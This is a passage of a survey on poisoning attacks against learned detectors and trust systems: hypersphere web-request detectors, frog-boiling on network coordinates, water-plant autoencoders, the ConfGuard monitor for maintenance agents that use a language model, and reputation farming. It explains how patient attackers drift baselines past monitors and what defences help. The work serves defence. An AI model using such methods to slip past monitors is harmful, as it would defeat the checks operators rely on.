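The detector treats each web request as a point in a space with many dimensions. In the version Kloft and Laskov tested, each dimension measures how often a particular three-byte sequence occurs in the request, so similar requests lie close together. The centre is the average of the requests the detector has learned from. The detector accepts any request within a certain distance of the centre, called the radius.

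Every accepted request moves the centre slightly, and the detector learns nothing from rejected requests. The radius stays fixed. In the journal version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain that operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at alarms, and that attackers could also poison a radius that adjusted itself.

The attacker wants to get one particular request past the detector. The request contains an exploit, input that makes a vulnerable program run the attacker's code. The attacker can send new requests but cannot change or delete stored ones. Kloft and Laskov also assume the attacker always knows where the centre is, since someone who eavesdrops on the same server sees roughly the data the detector learns from.

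The displacement D is the distance the attacker has dragged the centre towards the exploit, measured in radii. An exploit three radii from the original centre gets through once D reaches 2, because it is then one radius from the new centre.

The most useful request for poisoning the detector lies on the straight line from its current centre to the exploit, exactly one radius from the centre, where the detector only just accepts it.

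### Keeping everything, or keeping a window

Suppose the detector has learned from n clean requests and never discards any. The attacker's first request is one of n + 1, so it moves the average by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. The next moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i requests the total is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i),

which is always less than ln(1 + i/n), where ln is the natural logarithm. To reach a displacement D, the attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) requests, where e is about 2.718. The effort grows exponentially with the distance. With n = 1,000, a displacement of 2 takes 6,389 requests.

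Nelson and Joseph first analysed this case in 2006, as Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) recount in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*. The result is reassuring, but a detector this hard to poison is just as hard to update. If it has learned from 100,000 requests and the owner then redesigns the website, it needs another 100,000 requests to move halfway to the new average. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, call unlimited memory unrealistic for this reason.

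The alternative is to hold n constant. In the simplest version, the detector stores only the centre and moves it 1/n of the way towards each request it accepts. Each of the attacker's requests lies one radius ahead of the centre, so it moves the centre by 1/n of a radius. The steps never get smaller, so D = i/n after i requests.

| Displacement D | Requests needed if the detector keeps everything (n = 1,000) | Requests needed with a fixed window (n = 1,000) |
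|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

A longer window slows the attacker in proportion to its length, but it slows honest updates just as much. Kloft and Laskov suggest a longer window as a compromise.

Other ways of making room in the window do not help the defender. Discarding a random stored request gives an average displacement of i/n. Discarding the oldest one, as an ordinary sliding window does, is worse for the defender, because the oldest request lies further behind the centre than an average one and so the centre moves further each time. For n = 1,000, the attacker would reach a displacement of 2 after about 1,160 requests instead of 2,000. The number of requests needed still grows linearly with the displacement, but in the long run the centre moves twice as fast.

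Kloft and Laskov had more hope for a rule that discards the stored request most similar to the new one, because this keeps the window varied. They simulated attacks on a window of 100 points in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions, and the attacker's progress was again linear. The rule resisted attack about as well as unlimited memory when there were few dimensions, but less well than moving the centre by a fixed fraction when there were many, as there are in web requests.

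### Limiting the attacker's share

All of these results assume that every new request comes from the attacker. On a working website, honest visitors keep sending requests too, and these pull the centre back.

Let v be the attacker's share of incoming requests, and suppose that honest requests still average out at the original centre. Each attacker's request pushes the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. Each honest request pulls it back by D/n on average, because the detector moves the centre 1/n of the way towards it. The push is always the same size, while the pull grows as the centre gets further from home. The two balance when

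v = (1 − v) × D, or D = v/(1 − v).

The expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre at most 0.053 radii on average. If the window is 1,000 requests, the centre covers 61% of that distance in the first 1,000 requests and 99% in the first 5,000, and another million would add almost nothing. This guarantee is much stronger than the exponential one, because unlimited memory only makes a distant target hard to reach.

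The limit applies only to the centre's average displacement and does not depend on the length of the window. The length does affect how much the centre varies around that average. For a window of 1,000 and a share of 5%, Kloft and Laskov's variance formula gives a standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii, nearly half the limit. An attacker who can see the centre could wait until chance has moved it in the desired direction. With a window of 100,000, the standard deviation is at most 0.0024 radii. Kloft and Laskov simulated this longer window over 500,000 requests, and the displacement stayed close to the formula.

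According to the formula, the attacker would need two-thirds of the traffic to move the centre by two radii. The attacker could probably do it with less, because the formula assumes that the detector accepts every honest request. Honest requests lie within one radius of the original centre, so once the centre had moved two radii, the detector would reject practically all of them. Nothing would then pull the centre back, and the attacker would supply all the data the detector learned from.

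### Reloading a safe state

An attack that pushes honest requests out of the accepted region causes false alarms. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the operator reload a copy of the centre saved before the attack if the false-positive rate rises above a limit α, which forces the attacker to start again. The 2010 version also switches off learning for a while.

This changes the balance in two ways. Up to a share α of honest requests no longer pulls the centre back. The rejected ones also tend to be those furthest from the exploit, so the accepted ones lean slightly towards it. Taking the worst case for both, Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement is at most

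(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

With a 5% share and a false-positive limit of 1%, this comes to about 0.063 radii, which is higher than the earlier 0.053 because that calculation ignored rejected honest requests. The brake stops a successful attacker from driving out the honest data and then moving freely, but it does not reduce what a small attacker can do.

The proof assumes that honest requests are spread symmetrically around the centre along the line to the exploit. Otherwise, a reload could itself shift the balance in the attacker's favour. Kloft and Laskov admit that some versions of the detector break this condition, but they found that their formulas still predicted the experimental results well.

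To use this brake, an operator has to measure false positives without knowing which requests are honest. The total alarm rate is usually a good substitute, since nearly all alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate, and only then letting the detector learn from it.

Choosing the limit is harder. If it is too low, ordinary fluctuations switch learning off almost permanently, and an attacker could presumably exceed the limit on purpose to keep the detector out of date. If it is too high, the attack succeeds before anyone reloads anything.

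The saved copy also becomes outdated. If an operator reloads January's centre in June, honest traffic may have changed enough to trigger the limit again. A copy from last week would fit better, but a slow attacker may already have poisoned it. This dilemma does not arise in Kloft and Laskov's model, where honest traffic never changes and the original centre therefore stays clean and current.

### The test on real web traffic

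Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 requests to a web server at the German research institute Fraunhofer FIRST over ten days and drew 2,950 at random. For attacks, they used 69 examples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. They adjusted the examples to resemble the server's ordinary requests in every respect except the malicious content.

In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all new data. The detector started with 250 honest requests and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and each new request it learned from replaced the most similar stored one. The attacker got every exploit accepted after overwriting between 2% and 35% of the training data, or fewer than 90 requests. The 2010 paper gives the lower figure as 0%, which the journal version corrects to 2%.

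The attack progressed at about half the rate of i/n. A real web request has to be a valid string of bytes, so the attacker could only approximate the ideal poison. The approximations also tended to be long, which might attract attention.

So few requests sufficed because the exploits were already close to normal, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the accepted region. At these distances, the difference between exponential and linear effort is very small. With n = 1,000, the most distant exploit would take 179 requests against a fixed window and 196 against a detector that keeps everything. Unlimited memory would have made the detector unable to adapt, while increasing the number of requests needed by less than a tenth.

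For each exploit, Kloft and Laskov then calculated the critical share, the share of traffic at which the limit v/(1 − v) equals the distance the attacker has to cover. Their summary gives a range of 5% to 20%, but the individual values run from 5.5% to 15.2%. The critical share was between 13% and 15.2% for 15 of the 20 exploits and below 10% for the other five.

These shares come from the formula, not from 20 separate attacks. Kloft and Laskov checked the two extremes by simulation:

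| Exploit | Predicted critical share | Attack failed with | Attack succeeded with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to normal traffic | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Furthest from normal traffic | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions are very accurate for such a simplified model. But the simulation could not test the assumption that honest traffic stays the same. The researchers randomly drew one set of honest requests and reused it throughout the attack, so any changes over the ten days were already mixed together.

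### When honest traffic changes

If the average honest request shifts towards the exploit, the balance point shifts by the same distance. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can cover only 0.053 radii, so an exploit at 0.179 radii would normally fail. If honest traffic drifts the remaining 0.126 radii towards the exploit, the exploit gets through. The attacker does not have to cause that drift and can keep trying until it happens.

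Freezing the detector would remove this opportunity, but it is often impractical. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) cites a study of two datasets recorded at different times at the same industrial test site. The process had changed so much in between that a detector trained on the older data could become useless. Its operators would have to retrain it, which would give the attacker the same opportunity again.

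Later theory offers a possible solution when several sources take measurements at the same time. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) studies a set of sensors, a fixed fraction of which are faulty or controlled by an attacker. The system must estimate the average in each round before it sees the next, and the true average may change between rounds. The defender can compare sensors with one another as well as with the past, so legitimate change need not look like an attack. A website that receives a single stream of requests from strangers has no such sensors to compare.

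### Whether the attacker's share really has a limit

Kloft and Laskov argue that producing 5% to 20% of the traffic on a very popular site would be exorbitantly expensive for an attacker. On a site with 100 million honest requests a day, even the easiest exploit would take 5.8 million malicious requests a day. But the server in their experiment received only about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would have needed between 840 and 2,600 a day, which is fewer than two a minute.

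A small site therefore cannot rely on its traffic to limit the attacker. The defender can instead cap how many requests from each source enter the training data. The server can still answer requests over the cap, so this does not require blocking anyone.

A cap on how much training data each source can supply protects the detector only if new sources are hard to obtain. Suppose the Fraunhofer server had taken at most ten training requests a day from each internet address. A single address could then supply less than 0.1% of the data, and an attacker would need between 84 and 260 addresses. That would hinder an amateur but not the groups behind recent password attacks. The password spray that Huntress observed in July 2026 used roughly 12,800 addresses, and with ten requests from each, it could have supplied about 90% of the server's training data.

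In some systems the attacker may not need fake identities. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) argues that attackers can realistically poison a significant fraction of a training set when the data come from sensors and other connected devices they can break into. These devices are genuine, so they would pass an identity check. The attacker still has to avoid detection, because a defender who notices the poison may discard the whole training set.

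The limit also applies only to data that arrive after learning begins, because Kloft and Laskov assume that the original centre comes from clean data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data Contamination* (2026) notes that research on industrial detectors has concentrated on poisoning during continuous updates and has not fully covered contamination of the initial training data. If an attacker is already present when the operator collects those data, the safe state is poisoned too, and reloading it restores the attacker's progress.

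Defenders can try to clean the data before using it, for example by training many small models on different parts of the data and discarding anything that some of them flag as abnormal. Kloft and Laskov expect this to fail against an attacker who knows the small models, because the attacker can choose requests that none of them would flag.

### Stronger averages and more complex detectors

The centre moves easily because it is a plain average. Much as Antidote replaced variance with medians, a defender could use a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values before averaging the rest. Yao and Sundaram (2022), in *Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption*, developed a version for data that arrive one item at a time at several connected machines. Their method may reduce the damage from a given share of poisoned data, but it still relies on the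 two assumptions that are hardest to guarantee: that the corrupted share stays below a known limit, and that the honest data all come from one unchanging distribution.

Other work suggests that attackers are more capable. Detectors often transform their inputs mathematically before measuring distances, and the ideal poison in the transformed space may not correspond to any real input. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which concerns a common type of classifier, describes this as a serious handicap for earlier attacks, including Kloft and Laskov's, and avoids it by constructing poison directly as real inputs. Kloft and Laskov's bounds still hold, because they already allow the attacker to place poison anywhere in the accepted region. But defenders can rely less on the practical difficulties that halved the attacker's speed in the web experiment.

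For many detectors, no one has derived a formula like v/(1 − v). In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava estimates the smallest number of poisoned samples an attacker would be expected to need, including for attacks the defender has not seen. An operator can use such an estimate to judge risk, but not to rule out an attack.

Detectors based on neural networks can behave quite differently from a simple average. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* tested one such detector, CADE, which also measures distance from a centre, but in a space that a neural network learns from the training data. Retraining on poisoned data therefore changes both the space and the centre.

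In that experiment, adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. The network has to keep different samples far enough apart to reconstruct each of them, and room near the centre of the harmless class is limited. With more poisoned samples, a small network placed samples with the attacker's trigger further from that centre. In one set-up, their average distance rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned samples increased from 100 to 1,000. A larger network showed no such increase on the same data.

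A defender should not rely on this effect, since it depends on the size of the network and on how the attacker prepares the poison. But it means the displacement bounds do not carry over to such detectors. Kloft and Laskov could add up the effect of each request because the space and the radius stayed fixed, whereas both can change in a network that relearns its own space.

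## Latency reports and industrial sensors that drift in small steps

Kloft and Laskov could limit a small attacker's progress because legitimate requests kept pulling the detector's centre back and its radius never changed. Many other defences reject sudden jumps but accept small changes and update on them, which leaves them open to gradual poisoning. Researchers have shown this with reports of network delay, sensors at a water treatment plant and predictions of engine wear.

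### Frog-boiling on PlanetLab

File-sharing programs work faster when each computer downloads from others nearby. Measuring the delay between every pair of computers would take too many messages, so some programs give each computer network coordinates, which are a position in an imaginary space. The distance between two positions estimates a message's round-trip time. Each computer regularly gets the positions of a few peers and measures the real delay to each. It then moves its own position closer to a peer's if the estimate was too long, and further away if it was too short.

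A dishonest peer can disrupt this by reporting a false position. Zage and Nita-Rotaru therefore proposed an outlier filter, which ignores reports that are too far from those a computer has accepted, or that change too quickly. Rejected reports do not enter the filter's history.

*The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) tested the filter on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers. Dishonest computers shifted the position they reported by about 2 milliseconds each time a victim asked, always in the same direction. The filter accepted each shift because it was small.

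Without attackers, the median error was 0.11, meaning a typical estimate of delay was wrong by 11%. With 5% of the computers dishonest, the error rose to 0.28 after two hours and 0.57 after 14 hours. These patient attackers did more damage despite the filter than clumsy ones did to a system without a filter, where the error stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 when 11% of computers reported random positions.

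The final damage is better established than how quickly it occurs. More than six hours into an attack with 11% of computers dishonest, the paper reports an error of 0.25, which is lower than the error it reports after two hours with half as many attackers.

A small group can have this much effect because a peer's pull grows with the distance it reports. In a simplified one-dimensional model, suppose a share v of a victim's peers claim to be at a distance T, while honest peers pull the victim toward zero. The forces balance at a distance of v × T. Chan-Tin and colleagues set the target at 2,000 milliseconds in each dimension, so 5% of peers could move a victim about 100 milliseconds. The attacker can make up for having few dishonest peers by choosing a larger T, provided the filter lets those peers move their reports far enough.

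Attackers can also use the method for more specific purposes. In one test, 6% of the computers pushed the rest into two groups that drifted apart. In another, 11% posed as close neighbours of chosen victims, and a victim's nearest neighbour was one of these attackers 41% of the time. A file-sharing program would try to download from that neighbour first.

### Detecting the drift by its effects

The filter checks one report at a time, but slow drift also makes the whole system less accurate. In *Securing Application-Level Topology Estimation Networks* (2011), Becker, Seibert and colleagues used that loss of accuracy to detect attacks. They tracked the median error that computers estimated for their own positions, how it had changed over the last four readings, and whether the change was speeding up. They trained classifiers on readings labelled as calm or under attack.

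The best classifiers were decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. On 500 PlanetLab computers, they detected 96% to 98% of the readings taken during frog-boiling and wrongly flagged 3% to 5% of calm readings. In simulations, they detected even an attack a thousand times slower. Support vector machines detected only 80% to 86% of the attack readings on PlanetLab and wrongly flagged 15% to 21% of calm ones.

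The trees did much worse when attackers switched between several methods and left few calm periods. In one sequence on PlanetLab, only 5% of the recording was calm, and one tree wrongly flagged 95% of the calm readings. When half of the recording was calm, false-positive rates were between 5% and 14%. An attacker who is active most of the time can leave a classifier without enough examples of normal behaviour.

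Even the good results probably overstate how well this would work in practice. Becker and colleagues trained each tree on a random nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, so the tree had usually seen readings from just before and after each test reading. The results show that slow drift leaves a recognisable trace, but not that a tree trained on one attack would recognise the next. The attackers also did not try to evade the classifier. And an alarm shows only that an attack is under way, so the operator still has to find out which computers are sending false reports.

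### Two verdicts on a water plant's detector

In an industrial plant, small computers called controllers read sensors and operate pumps and valves. If an attacker makes a level sensor report that a full tank is nearly empty, the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. Many proposed detectors of such attacks use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings and reconstructs them. It learns to reconstruct normal readings accurately, so a large error suggests that something is wrong.

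In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested whether gradual poisoning works on an autoencoder detector that retrains only on recent readings that raised no alarm. Their attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. The researchers wrote two programs to search for a series of false readings that would pass as normal and gradually lead the detector to accept a planned attack.

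The researchers used recordings from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for research in Singapore, and chose ten attacks that falsified sensor readings. They could not hide any of the attacks at its recorded size, but four went undetected when scaled down to between a third and 70% of their original size. One of the four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the alarm threshold. A lower threshold stopped that attack, and giving the detector two more related sensors stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate because the sensors in a physical process depend on one another.

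Later that year they reached a different result with Battista Biggio. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, all seven of the SWaT attacks they tried succeeded in at least some settings. The detector again learned only from readings that raised no alarm, so that rule does not explain the difference. The later paper does not discuss the earlier result, but their designs differed in several ways:

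| | First paper | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | ten, on several kinds of sensor | seven, all on water-level sensors |
| Source of attack data | recorded attacks | similar changes made to normal recordings |
| False readings | mostly far outside the normal range | at most one normal range from the true reading |
| Consecutive readings judged together | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Sensors in the model | 2, then up to 4 | 3 or 4 |
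| Attacks hidden at the chosen full size | none | all seven in some settings |

The attack data are probably the main reason. In one recorded attack, the false reading reached 1.81 on a scale where the highest normal reading was 1. The follow-up had no record of the true readings during the attacks, so the researchers simulated the attacks by altering normal data. A normal reading shifted by one full normal range may still land on a value that is common in the detector's training data, although at the wrong time, and the detector then has to change less to accept it.

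The follow-up also casts doubt on extra sensors as a remedy. It tested two attacks on the first water tank with the same four sensors that had stopped even reduced attacks in the first paper. With the shortest sequences of readings, the attacker needed only one or two batches of false data. Operators should therefore not rely on extra sensors alone, though the result does not prove them useless, because the detectors were trained differently and the attacks were not identical.

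The follow-up tested three other defences:

- **A lower alarm threshold.** Halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 made several attacks harder and stopped some completely. On the SWaT recordings, the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms.
- **Longer sequences.** Judging 20 or 30 readings together usually forced the attacker to supply more false data. The detector's overall score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell only from 0.846 to about 0.83.
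- **Two detectors.** On artificial data, hiding one attack took 8 batches of false data against a detector with short sequences and 5 against one with long sequences. When either detector could raise the alarm, it took 62 batches, or about six times the original training data.

The lower threshold seems to have the fewest drawbacks of these options, but SWaT's normal recordings cover only seven days. A plant that changes more over a year may need the tolerance that the lower threshold removes.

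In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues examined how much an attacker has to know about the detector. They created poisoned data for an autoencoder and used it against a different kind of neural network. The poisoning failed in all 70 tests, though it reduced that network's error on the planned attack. Keeping the type of detector secret would therefore help, at least against an attacker who cannot test the poisoned data first.

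### An engine monitor based on physics

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule maintenance. The monitor is based on a physical law, which an attacker's data cannot shift as it could a learned baseline. In these systems, a program estimates from sensor readings how many operating cycles a machine has left, and a language model uses the estimate to decide whether to order maintenance. An attacker who slightly alters the readings can make a healthy engine seem worn out, or a failing one seem healthy.

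Without a repair, an engine's remaining life never increases, and each cycle of use reduces it by at most one. ConfGuard takes the last 30 estimates it accepted for an engine, adjusts each for the cycles that have passed since, and uses the median as its reference. If a new estimate is too far above or below the reference, a person has to decide. A simpler check tests only whether the estimate lies within a fixed range of 0 to 125 cycles.

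Arunkumar and colleagues tested both checks on simulated data from 100 engines. They divided each engine's history into overlapping windows of 30 cycles and counted how often an attack would lead to unnecessary maintenance on a healthy engine:

| Attack | Engines where ConfGuard raised an alarm before harm | Healthy windows with a false maintenance order, ConfGuard | The same, fixed range |
|---|---|---|---|
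| The same disturbance on every engine | 100% | 14.2% | 100% |
| Tailored to the engine, ignoring the monitor | 100% | 13.8% | 100% |
| Patient, within the permitted step each time | 0% | 63.8% | 100% |

The fixed range raised no alarm before harm in any of the three attacks. ConfGuard caught both overt attackers on every engine but never caught the patient one. The patient attacker is an idealised worst case that can choose the most useful estimate within reach in every window.

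The patient attack works because the monitor has to allow for error. An engine can lose only one cycle of life per cycle of use, but honest estimates of its remaining life jump around. In a version that kept only five past estimates, the tolerance was 18 cycles. The attacker uses all of that tolerance in one window, and the accepted estimate then shifts the reference.

Stricter settings helped only a little. When the five-estimate version sent 16.5% of clean windows to a person instead of 3%, the patient attacker's success rate fell from 86.8% to 77.5%. A longer memory helped more, and the standard version, with 30 estimates, reduced the success rate to 63.8%.

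ConfGuard did much better against an attacker with only one chance. Altering a single window within ConfGuard's limits could cause a false maintenance order in 4.6% of healthy windows, compared with 52.9% under the fixed range. The researchers also tried a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, the measure used in PlanetLab's outlier filter. The detector stopped the standard disturbance completely, but an attacker who knew its threshold succeeded in 50.4% of the healthy windows tested.

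The results are less informative about the more dangerous attack, which hides a failing engine. A patient attacker succeeded in 22.1% of the relevant windows, with or without a monitor. The altered readings could typically raise an estimate by only about 9 cycles but lower it by 67, so the estimating program, not ConfGuard, limited the attack.

### References that the attacker cannot move

ConfGuard's reference consists of estimates that the attacker may have influenced. Arunkumar and colleagues tried updating it only at inspections, so that an attacker could not shift it in between. Inspections every 25 cycles cut the patient attacker's success rate to 48%, from 63.8% with continuous updates. Inspections every 50 cycles raised it slightly, to 65.5%, because the old reference no longer matched the engine and the monitor had to accept a wider range. The researchers regard this as a partial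 fix. A complete one would need a reference that the attacker cannot write to, such as an engineer's own measurement of wear.

An independent measurement has to be accurate enough to reveal the drift. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and 10 cubic metres of water pass through it every hour. An attacker lowers the reported level by one extra centimetre an hour, so after 100 hours the report is a metre too low and 10 cubic metres of water are unaccounted for. Flow meters accurate only to 1% might not reveal this, because 1,000 cubic metres have passed through by then and the meters' own error could also be 10 cubic metres. Waiting longer does not help, because the missing volume and the possible meter error grow at the same rate.

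A float switch near the rim of the tank avoids this problem because it turns off the pump when the water reaches it, regardless of what the level sensor has reported for the past 100 hours. The switch may not reveal the attack any earlier, but it prevents the overflow.

The switch needs its own wiring and protection. Plants often install spare sensors in case one breaks, but *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* points out that these usually share the same location, protection and supplier. An attacker who can falsify one can probably falsify the others.

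Independent checkers can fail in a similar way. *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, a longer study by Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues, describes an attack on Veracity, a coordinate system in which other computers act as witnesses and check each reported position. The witnesses tolerate small errors, so the attackers could lie in small steps and split the network in two. A likely reason is that the witnesses' own positions came from the same network and drifted with it. The attack also beat a filter whose settings came from trusted computers that communicated only with one another. Those computers decided how large a change to accept but did not verify the positions.

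A fixed limit can also be built into a detector. The autoencoder in the follow-up SWaT study could not output values more than half a normal range above or below normal readings. In tests on artificial data, the search programs could, given unlimited time, make it accept any attack that this cap did not rule out. The cap worked however long the attacker waited, but serious attacks remained possible because a tank can overflow while its sensor reports an ordinary level.

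Fixed limits may also give an attacker a way to stop a plant. Kravchik and colleagues studied a simulated chemical plant that shuts down automatically when a pressure, temperature or liquid level leaves its safe range. Large false readings triggered an immediate shutdown, and the plant's controllers corrected for small and medium ones. But some false readings caused a shutdown in another part of the plant after the sensor had returned to normal. The safety limits prevented physical damage, but the attacker's goal was to halt production.

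ConfGuard has the same weakness, since it passes every suspicious estimate to a person. An attacker who wanted to overload the maintenance staff could force it to pass them 96.1% of cases. Such an attack would at least be obvious, and the agent would not order any wrong repairs. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest limiting how many cases each machine can pass on, but they did not test this. The operator would also still have to decide what to do with an engine that has used up its quota.

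## Trust scores for sellers, network peers and software contributors

Unlike the detectors in the water plant and on the internet backbone, which check data, some systems assess the participants who send it. Marketplaces, file-sharing networks and sensor networks often give each participant a trust score, a number based on how past dealings with them turned out. People who maintain shared software make a similar judgement informally when they decide whose changes to accept. Attackers can loosen any of these defences through reputation farming.

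A common formula is the beta score:

trust = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad deals so far. A newcomer scores 1/2, and one good deal raises that to 2/3. The score estimates the chance that the next deal will be good, assuming the observer knew nothing about the participant at the start.

After 98 good deals and no bad ones, the score is 99/100, or 0.99. Ten frauds in a row lower it only to 99/110, or 0.90, and it takes 98 frauds in total to bring it back to a newcomer's 0.5. The formula assumes that a seller's chance of a bad deal never changes, so it ignores the order of the deals. A seller with ten bad deals scattered among 98 good ones may just be slightly careless, but gets the same 0.90 as one whose ten bad deals all came at the end and who has probably started stealing.

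### Small sales that pay for a large fraud

The basic score also ignores the size of each deal. Suppose a seller delivers 98 phone cases at €5 each, losing €1 on every one, and then takes €2,000 for a laptop that never ships. The good record cost €98, and the fraud lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.98.

A marketplace could weight each deal by its price. The seller would then have €490 of good business and €2,000 of bad, for a score of 0.20. This would protect only later buyers. The weighted score would have been above 0.99 before the fraud, so the laptop's buyer would have had no warning.

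Protecting the first victim requires an exposure cap, which limits how much harm an actor can do at once, however trusted the actor is. If sellers could list goods at no more than five times the price of their most expensive completed sale, this seller could have charged at most €25. But that particular cap is easy to raise. Three more honest sales, at €25, €125 and €625, would bring it above €2,000, and the buyers could be accomplices.

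### Trust that falls faster than it rises

*A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (Kang and Wu, 2014) studies on-off attacks in networks where viewers pass chunks of video to one another. An attacker who sends one corrupted chunk after every two clean ones can keep a beta score above 0.5 indefinitely.

The standard reply is to make trust fall faster than it rises. Kang and Wu proposed this formula for a peer's direct experience of another:

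trust = e^(−ρ × bad) × good / (good + η)

A larger ρ makes each corrupted chunk more damaging, and a larger η makes trust grow more slowly. They call a score resistant to on-off attacks if any number of corrupted chunks lowers it by more than the same number of clean chunks would raise it. Their proof gives the condition

ρ > ln(1 + 1/η).

With η = 1, the limit is ln 2, and at that limit each corrupted chunk halves the score. A peer with 98 clean chunks has a score of 0.99. One corrupted chunk reduces it to 0.49, and ten reduce it to 0.001.

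The proof has a gap because one step assumes that the peer already has a good enough history. With η = 10 and ρ only just above the limit, a peer with six clean chunks still gains more from another clean chunk than it loses from a corrupted one. Once it has seven, it loses more from a single corrupted chunk than it gains from a single clean one. With η = 1, the value Kang and Wu used in their simulations, the peer needs only one clean chunk for this to hold.

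In those simulations, the trust score of a peer that corrupted half of its chunks fell below 0.1 within ten interactions. A score that measured only the share of clean chunks stayed above 0.5 for the same peer. Groups were harder to stop. When ten attackers took turns misbehaving and recommended one another, their scores fell more slowly than when five did, because each had to misbehave less often.

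This severity also penalizes honest peers, because a chunk damaged by network congestion looks the same as one corrupted by an attacker. A single such chunk takes a peer's direct score below 0.5, the level at which Kang and Wu's system stops requesting data from that peer. They therefore let bad marks fade, though more slowly than good ones. After three half-lives, one corrupted chunk counts as an eighth of a chunk, and the score can rise to 0.92 again. An attacker can wait until then and cheat again, so the formula limits how often attackers can cheat but does not stop them.

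### What forgetting does to a score

Many trust systems give recent behaviour more weight by shrinking all earlier counts a little after each deal. The factor by which they shrink is the forgetting factor. This table compares a beta score that never forgets with one that reduces the old counts by 10% each time:

| Seller's history | Never forgets | Forgets 10% per deal |
|---|---|---|
| 98 honest deals | 0.99 | 0.92 |
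| then 1 fraud | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 5 frauds in total | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| then 10 honest deals | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 30 honest deals in total since the frauds | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Suppose buyers avoid any seller whose score is below 0.8. The seller can defraud 24 buyers in a row before the score without forgetting drops that low, but only two before the score with forgetting does. Three honest deals then bring the score with forgetting back above 0.8, and accomplices could supply those deals.

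Salimitari, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks*, found the same trade-off in a simulated network of 100 connected devices. Their trust score ran from −1 to 1, and the system was meant to ignore the devices' data whenever the score fell below zero. A plain average had still not fallen below zero after an attack of 50 time steps. An average that favoured recent steps fell quickly during an attack, but recovered just as quickly when the attack paused.

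Their alternative gives a bad step by a trusted network 99.9% of the weight in the new score, but gives each good step only 0.1% while the score is below zero. The score was still low 200 steps after the last attack. With the 0.1% weight, a score of −0.5 would need about 690 good steps, each worth 0.5, to get back to zero.

An honest network that has one very bad step by chance would have to wait just as long. Once the score is above zero, each good step makes up 99% of it, so a patient attacker regains nearly all the lost trust at once. Salimitari and colleagues did not test very patient attackers, because they considered an adversary who behaves honestly most of the time "not realistic".

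Harsh penalties also make sabotage easier when ratings come from strangers. If one complaint can halve a seller's score, a rival can halve it by making one purchase and complaining about it.

### Newer schemes and the attackers they faced

If a device seldom uses a service, a rating window that covers a fixed length of time may contain almost no ratings, and old misconduct disappears from it. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (Ziauddin, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a window that stretches back as far as necessary to hold a minimum number of ratings, which was five in the tests. It also applies a penalty that grows with the number of bad ratings in the window.

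The tests covered 12 patterns of on-off attack against this scheme and two older ones. This scheme gave the attacker a score between 2% and 71% lower than one of the older schemes did. The difference was largest when the attacker misbehaved for 30 seconds and then behaved well for 70, and smallest when it behaved well for 30 seconds and then misbehaved for 70. In the second pattern the misconduct was frequent and recent, so the older scheme detected it too.

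All the attackers followed a fixed timetable or misbehaved at random. None adapted to the rule, although the published settings suggest how one might have. The window held at most 20 ratings, which covered about 80 seconds in the main tests, and the system calculated scores every 100 seconds. If an attacker had misbehaved only in the first 20 seconds after each calculation, almost none of the resulting ratings should have remained in the window at the next one, but even the mildest attacker tested misbehaved for 30 seconds.

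*Trustworthy Mobile Edge Caching* (Ebrahimi, Taheri Javan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whitewashing, in which a cheat returns under a new name. Its system is designed for servers that store popular content close to mobile users. It makes participants authenticate themselves and keeps trust scores in a shared record that no single participant can alter. In simulations, the system could tell honest servers from malicious ones even with 10% noise in the data. That noise is random error, so coping with it is not evidence that the system could handle an attacker who plans around the rule.

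*Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* reviewed five trust systems for connected devices and found that none explicitly addressed fake identities or collusion.

### The price of a new name

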